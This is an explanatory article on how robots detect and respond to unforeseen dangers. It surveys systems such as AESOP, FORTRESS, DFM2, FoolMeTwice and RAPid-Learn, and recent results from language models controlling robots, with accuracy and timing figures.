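Sinha and colleagues tested the model's judgement separately on invented air-taxi scenes with either dangerous anomalies, such as a fighter jet, or harmless ones, such as a plane on a known flight path. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and overreacted to 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and overreacted to 28%. Without reasoning first, GPT-4 recognised only 65% of the dangerous anomalies. Newer models are better and sometimes much faster, but large ones can still take several seconds, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in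 the OLED tests.

Checking each alarm with a slow model also reduces needless interruptions. The detector in the earlier calculation produced about one true alarm and 100 false ones in 2.8 hours. If GPT-4's error rates applied, the robot would interrupt its task about 11 times instead of 101, and about 8% of the interruptions would be justified instead of 1%. But the model would misclassify one real danger in nine as a false alarm. At 18.9 seconds per answer, the robot would also spend about 32 minutes, almost a fifth of the time, moving cautiously while it waited.

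On a real drone, the system handled a few staged situations correctly. The drone went to the alternative pad when another drone occupied its landing pad, and hovered in a holding area when both pads were occupied. A keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

In a driving-simulator test, the fast check's accuracy depended on its input. The scenes imitated real failures, such as a car mistaking a stop sign on a billboard for an actual sign. With a perfect list of the objects in each scene, the best check caught 95% of anomalies and raised a false alarm in 5% of ordinary scenes. A version that worked directly on images caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate. Its false-alarm rate rose to 57% when its stored images came only from routes without anomalies, because unfamiliar streets looked like anomalies.

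### Preparing the slow answers in advance

In AESOP, designers still have to specify the fallbacks, and the robot has to wait for the language model after an alarm, when delay is most dangerous. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, a system that does most of the slow work before the alarm. While the robot operates normally, one model marks possible landing sites in the camera image and another lists kinds of danger, such as "High Temperature" or "Near Human". FORTRESS uses descriptions of safe scenes to calibrate how closely a new scene must resemble a danger to count as unsafe.

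After an alarm, the software checks the areas around nearby objects against the list and plans a path that avoids the unsafe ones. If it finds no safe path to one site, it tries another. On a drone, the steps took the following average times:

| Step | When it happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find landing sites | Before the alarm | 5.8 seconds |
| List dangers | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model |
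| Calibrate the check | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 seconds |
| Check for dangers | After the alarm | 0.011 seconds |
| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.3 seconds |

In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS planned a safe landing more than 90% of the time. It failed to find a plan only when every roof had something unsafe on it. On a legged robot in a room under construction, the check classified a person and a ladder as safe, but a person on a ladder as a worker injury risk.

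The check recognised 82% of unsafe scenes in that room and 98% of safe ones, an average of 90%. The reasoning model o3-mini, which judged each scene directly, averaged 87% but took about three seconds per answer. However, the 90% is for the best of several embedding models. Two others that did well on invented boat or driving scenes averaged only 73% and 66% on the robot's data. A designer preparing for unknown events has to choose a model before knowing which will work best.

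FORTRESS prepares for many more dangers than a design team would write down. One model listed 50 dangers to a drone in a city, including insect swarms, riots and nearby explosions. But the check may miss a danger that resembles nothing on the list, and designers still have to write general strategies, such as "land on an empty flat roof". The system does not yet handle moving goals, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic, or a robot that is already failing.

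Robot arms can use the same division between fast and slow. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a check for erratic movements with a vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing. The model helps detect when a robot is moving smoothly but making no progress.

### Finding the cause afterwards

Lists of possible dangers tend to be too long. In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) found that a vision-language model checking for hazards every four seconds listed 30 to 40 in a 40-second run. Only one was real, so precision was below 5%. The model also cannot easily determine which hazards matter to a particular robot. A wet floor is a danger to a robot on wheels but not to a drone.

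Their system, DFM2, waits until something actually disturbs the robot:

1. The robot first makes a calibration run in calm conditions, to establish how much it normally strays from its path.
2. If it later strays further than the resulting threshold, the software records images, distances and positions during the disturbance.
3. The software writes a short account of what happened, for example that the drone wanted to fly straight but drifted to the left. It sends this with an image to a vision-language model, which names the likely cause, such as a fan, or reports that the cause is unclear.
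4. The software finds the object in the image and stores its visual features in a "danger library".
5. It estimates how the disturbance varies around the object, so that the planner can avoid the worst areas.
6. From then on, the fast loop compares what the camera detects with the library. When it recognises a similar fan, the planner can choose a different path before the wind reaches the drone.

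The slow model is therefore needed only after the first encounter. With this method, precision was 85.7% for the best of four models and 65.7% for the worst.

The strength of the disturbance at position x is

f(x) = A × Σ exp(−½ × Q(x − cⱼ)) + b

The cⱼ are the centres of small cubes that make up the object, and Q increases with the distance from each centre. The software needs only a few measurements because it fits just four numbers: the strength A, the background level b, and how far the effect spreads horizontally and vertically. Because the formula adds up the effects of all the cubes, the software can predict a larger disturbance around a larger fan without relearning from scratch.

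Ravie and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone in a warehouse where fans, vents and windows blew it off course:

| Method | Runs the drone survived | Total deviation in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids physical obstacles only | 40.9% | 10.3 m |
| Predicts hazards and their effects beforehand | 59.1% | 8.0 m |
| Predicts hazards and keeps a set distance | 54.5% | 10.2 m |
| Learns hazards, keeps 1.5 m away | 68.2% | 12.9 m |
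| Learns hazards, keeps 2.5 m away | 72.7% | 7.4 m |
| Learns hazards and their effects (DFM2) | 81.8% | 2.9 m |

The survival rates favour learning from experience, but the experiment was small. The paper reports 25 runs, but its percentages fit 22. If there were 22, DFM2 survived 18 and the next best method 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger gap between DFM2 and the obstacle-avoiding drone, which survived nine, is more convincing. DFM2's deviation was also about 2.6 times smaller than the next best method's, although the paper reports a factor of more than three.

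A wheeled robot then used the same method for a different problem. Blank bedsheets in a corridor gave its camera nothing to track, so its position estimate became uncertain. DFM2 treated that uncertainty as the disturbance and learned to avoid the sheets. This reduced the average time with poor position estimates from 8.3 to 3.7 seconds per run across 40 successful trials. The method is not limited to one kind of danger, but the robot must be able to measure the danger's effect.

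However, the cause has to be visible. A "wet floor" sign can sometimes stand in for an invisible puddle, but the robot can't store anything for a gust with no visible source. DFM2 also queries the model only once per incident, so if the model wrongly identifies a harmless shelf as the source of the wind, the robot will avoid shelves and fly towards the next fan. Ravie and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over several encounters, which would make the library more reliable but expose the robot to the hazard more often.

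### Working out an unknown event by logic

An agent can also learn from a surprise without a pretrained model. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) describes one such agent, called FoolMeTwice. The paper takes an example from *The Princess Bride*, where the characters enter a swamp and meet dangers they know nothing about, such as sand that swallows people.

FoolMeTwice predicts the result of each action. If an observation contradicts the prediction, the agent searches for a history of known events that explains it. Each ordinary change to the history, such as inserting a known event, adds 1 point to the explanation's score, while assuming an unknown event adds 10. The agent chooses the explanation with the lowest score, so it assumes an unknown event only if an explanation using known events alone would be much more complicated.

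The agent then has to work out what triggers the unknown event. It does not know exactly when the event happened, so each surprise leaves several candidate situations. The agent looks for a set of conditions that fits at least one candidate from every surprise and none of the situations in which the event did not happen. In the swamp, it could learn that a person who stands on sandy ground and is not yet sinking will start to sink. After a single accident on sand under a tree, it might conclude instead that the tree is the trigger. If a learned rule later leads to wrong predictions, the agent can abandon it, with a penalty of 5 points, and learn a new one.

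In simulated navigation tasks, the agent's plans took significantly less time to carry out than those of an agent that did not learn. The agent's rules are readable, unlike a danger library, and a planner can reason with them. But the method assumes that nothing happens by chance, and its search for an explanation could take up to ten minutes. That delay is acceptable for an underwater vehicle that has found an oil plume and would need hours to surface, but a car in traffic could use the method only after the emergency.

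### Learning a new action when a plan fails

DARPA started its SAIL-ON programme in 2019 to fund AI that can cope with novelty in an open world. A typical test changes the objects or rules of a familiar game without warning. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022), which DARPA partly funded, addresses this kind of problem and tests its method on a 12-by-12 grid modelled on Minecraft, where an agent has to collect materials and make a pogo stick.

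The agent starts with a plan. If an action does not have the expected effect, for example because trees now break only with an axe, the agent learns a replacement by trial and error. It earns 1,000 points for reaching a situation from which the rest of the plan works, and loses 1 point per step. If it makes the goal unreachable, it loses 350 points and starts again. While exploring, it favours new objects, new actions and the action that failed. It stores what it learns and returns to its plan.

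Goel and colleagues compared three versions with two methods that adapt everything the agent learned before the change:

| Change in the game | Steps needed by the fastest version of RAPid-Learn | Steps needed by the faster comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe, which the agent must find | 1,300 | 98,000 |
| Agent must scrape planks from trees | 1,720 | 68,600 |
| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire; agent already has the axe and water | 4,020 | 176,000 |
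| Crafting table is on fire; agent must find water | 4,400 | 167,000 |
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 | Did not learn it |

These fastest versions then succeeded in 85% to 99% of test runs. RAPid-Learn is quicker because it keeps the parts of the plan that still work and learns only the missing part.

A robot that took one step per second would still need between 22 minutes and eight hours. The larger problem is that the agent learns partly by making its task impossible and starting again. In the game it loses 350 points each time this happens, but a real robot that destroys its only tool cannot restart. Goel and colleagues also note that trials cost much more on real robots, and that their method detects a change only if the change makes the plan fail.

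Many learning agents choose actions by the value of the states they lead to, meaning the reward the agent expects from there on. An agent has no value for a state it did not know existed, so it cannot compare that state with others. A 2025 mathematical proposal gives such a state the average value of all known states, which the agent then corrects with experience. For example, if the known states have values of 2, 5 and 11, the new one starts at 6. The proposal includes a proof that, over enough attempts, unknown states do not worsen the rate at which the agent's losses grow.

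The average is a reasonable starting point if the agent knows nothing about the new state, but it is much too optimistic for lava. The proof also covers total losses over many attempts, with a fresh start after each one, so it allows early disasters as long as they become rare.

### Language models that control robots

Pretrained models can also control a robot directly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026, general-purpose language models ranked first and second in a robot-control index, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On five benchmarks, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

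Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test closer to the problem of unanticipated events. A language model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

The usual way to teach a robot a task is to have a person operate it through the task hundreds of times and train a model on the recordings, a roboticist explains in the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. If five practice attempts and a model's own notes are enough, a robot could adapt to a new task within a day, without anyone collecting data first.

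Results on real hardware are also improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

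A model's success depends heavily on how it connects to the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests on another two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection task when it worked from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it chose ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier task.

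The text version restricted both what the model received and what it could do, so the test does not show which restriction did more harm. But the result suggests a risk for systems like AESOP, in which the slow model receives only a short description of the scene. If the description omits the relevant detail, the model cannot recover it from general knowledge.

### Do pretrained models bring universal competence closer?

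Pretrained models widen the range of situations a machine can handle. They have knowledge that applies to many situations, rather than the stored responses of a universal plan. This works because real situations share structure, just as shared structure made compact plans work in the blocks world. A few years ago, a robot that met an unfamiliar object could at best stop or call for help. Now it can often identify the object, name the danger and suggest a response.

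However, the ideal of universal competence also includes acting in time, where the gain is smaller. FORTRESS and DFM2 respond quickly because they do the slow reasoning before or after the emergency. Both therefore depend on a stored list of dangers, either predicted by a model or already encountered by the robot. Any other danger still requires slow reasoning, unless the robot has a fallback that works without it. Toropov had to adjust the robot set-up for the model's delay even in an object-selection task with no imminent collision.

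Errors are harder to deal with than delay because a wrong answer can sound as certain as a right one. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detects robot failures and explains them in free-form text. The model produces several answers, revises them over a few rounds and returns the one with the lowest measured uncertainty. This method helped raise the detection rate by up to 30% over earlier methods, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes with consistently high confidence. If a whole fleet uses the same model, every car may make that mistake in the same situation.

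A machine can limit the damage from a pretrained model's bad advice by treating the model as the complex controller in a Simplex architecture. The backup controller would then stop a car from hitting a wall, but if its rules do not cover lava, it would not stop the car from driving onto lava on the model's advice.

The strongest reason for doubt is that much of the recent progress depends on being able to try again. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The result was impressive after five iterations, and a bad painting wastes only paper.

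A robot that succeeds at a task 60% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, if it can retry without harm. If a single failure destroys the robot, it has about a 0.6% chance of getting through ten such tasks in a row.

Practising in simulation avoids the damage, and a language model can help by generating scenes the designers would not have thought of. But the simulator has to get the physics of those scenes right. For example, a model trained on text about floods can add water to a simulated road, but someone still has to measure how deep the water can be before the car floats.
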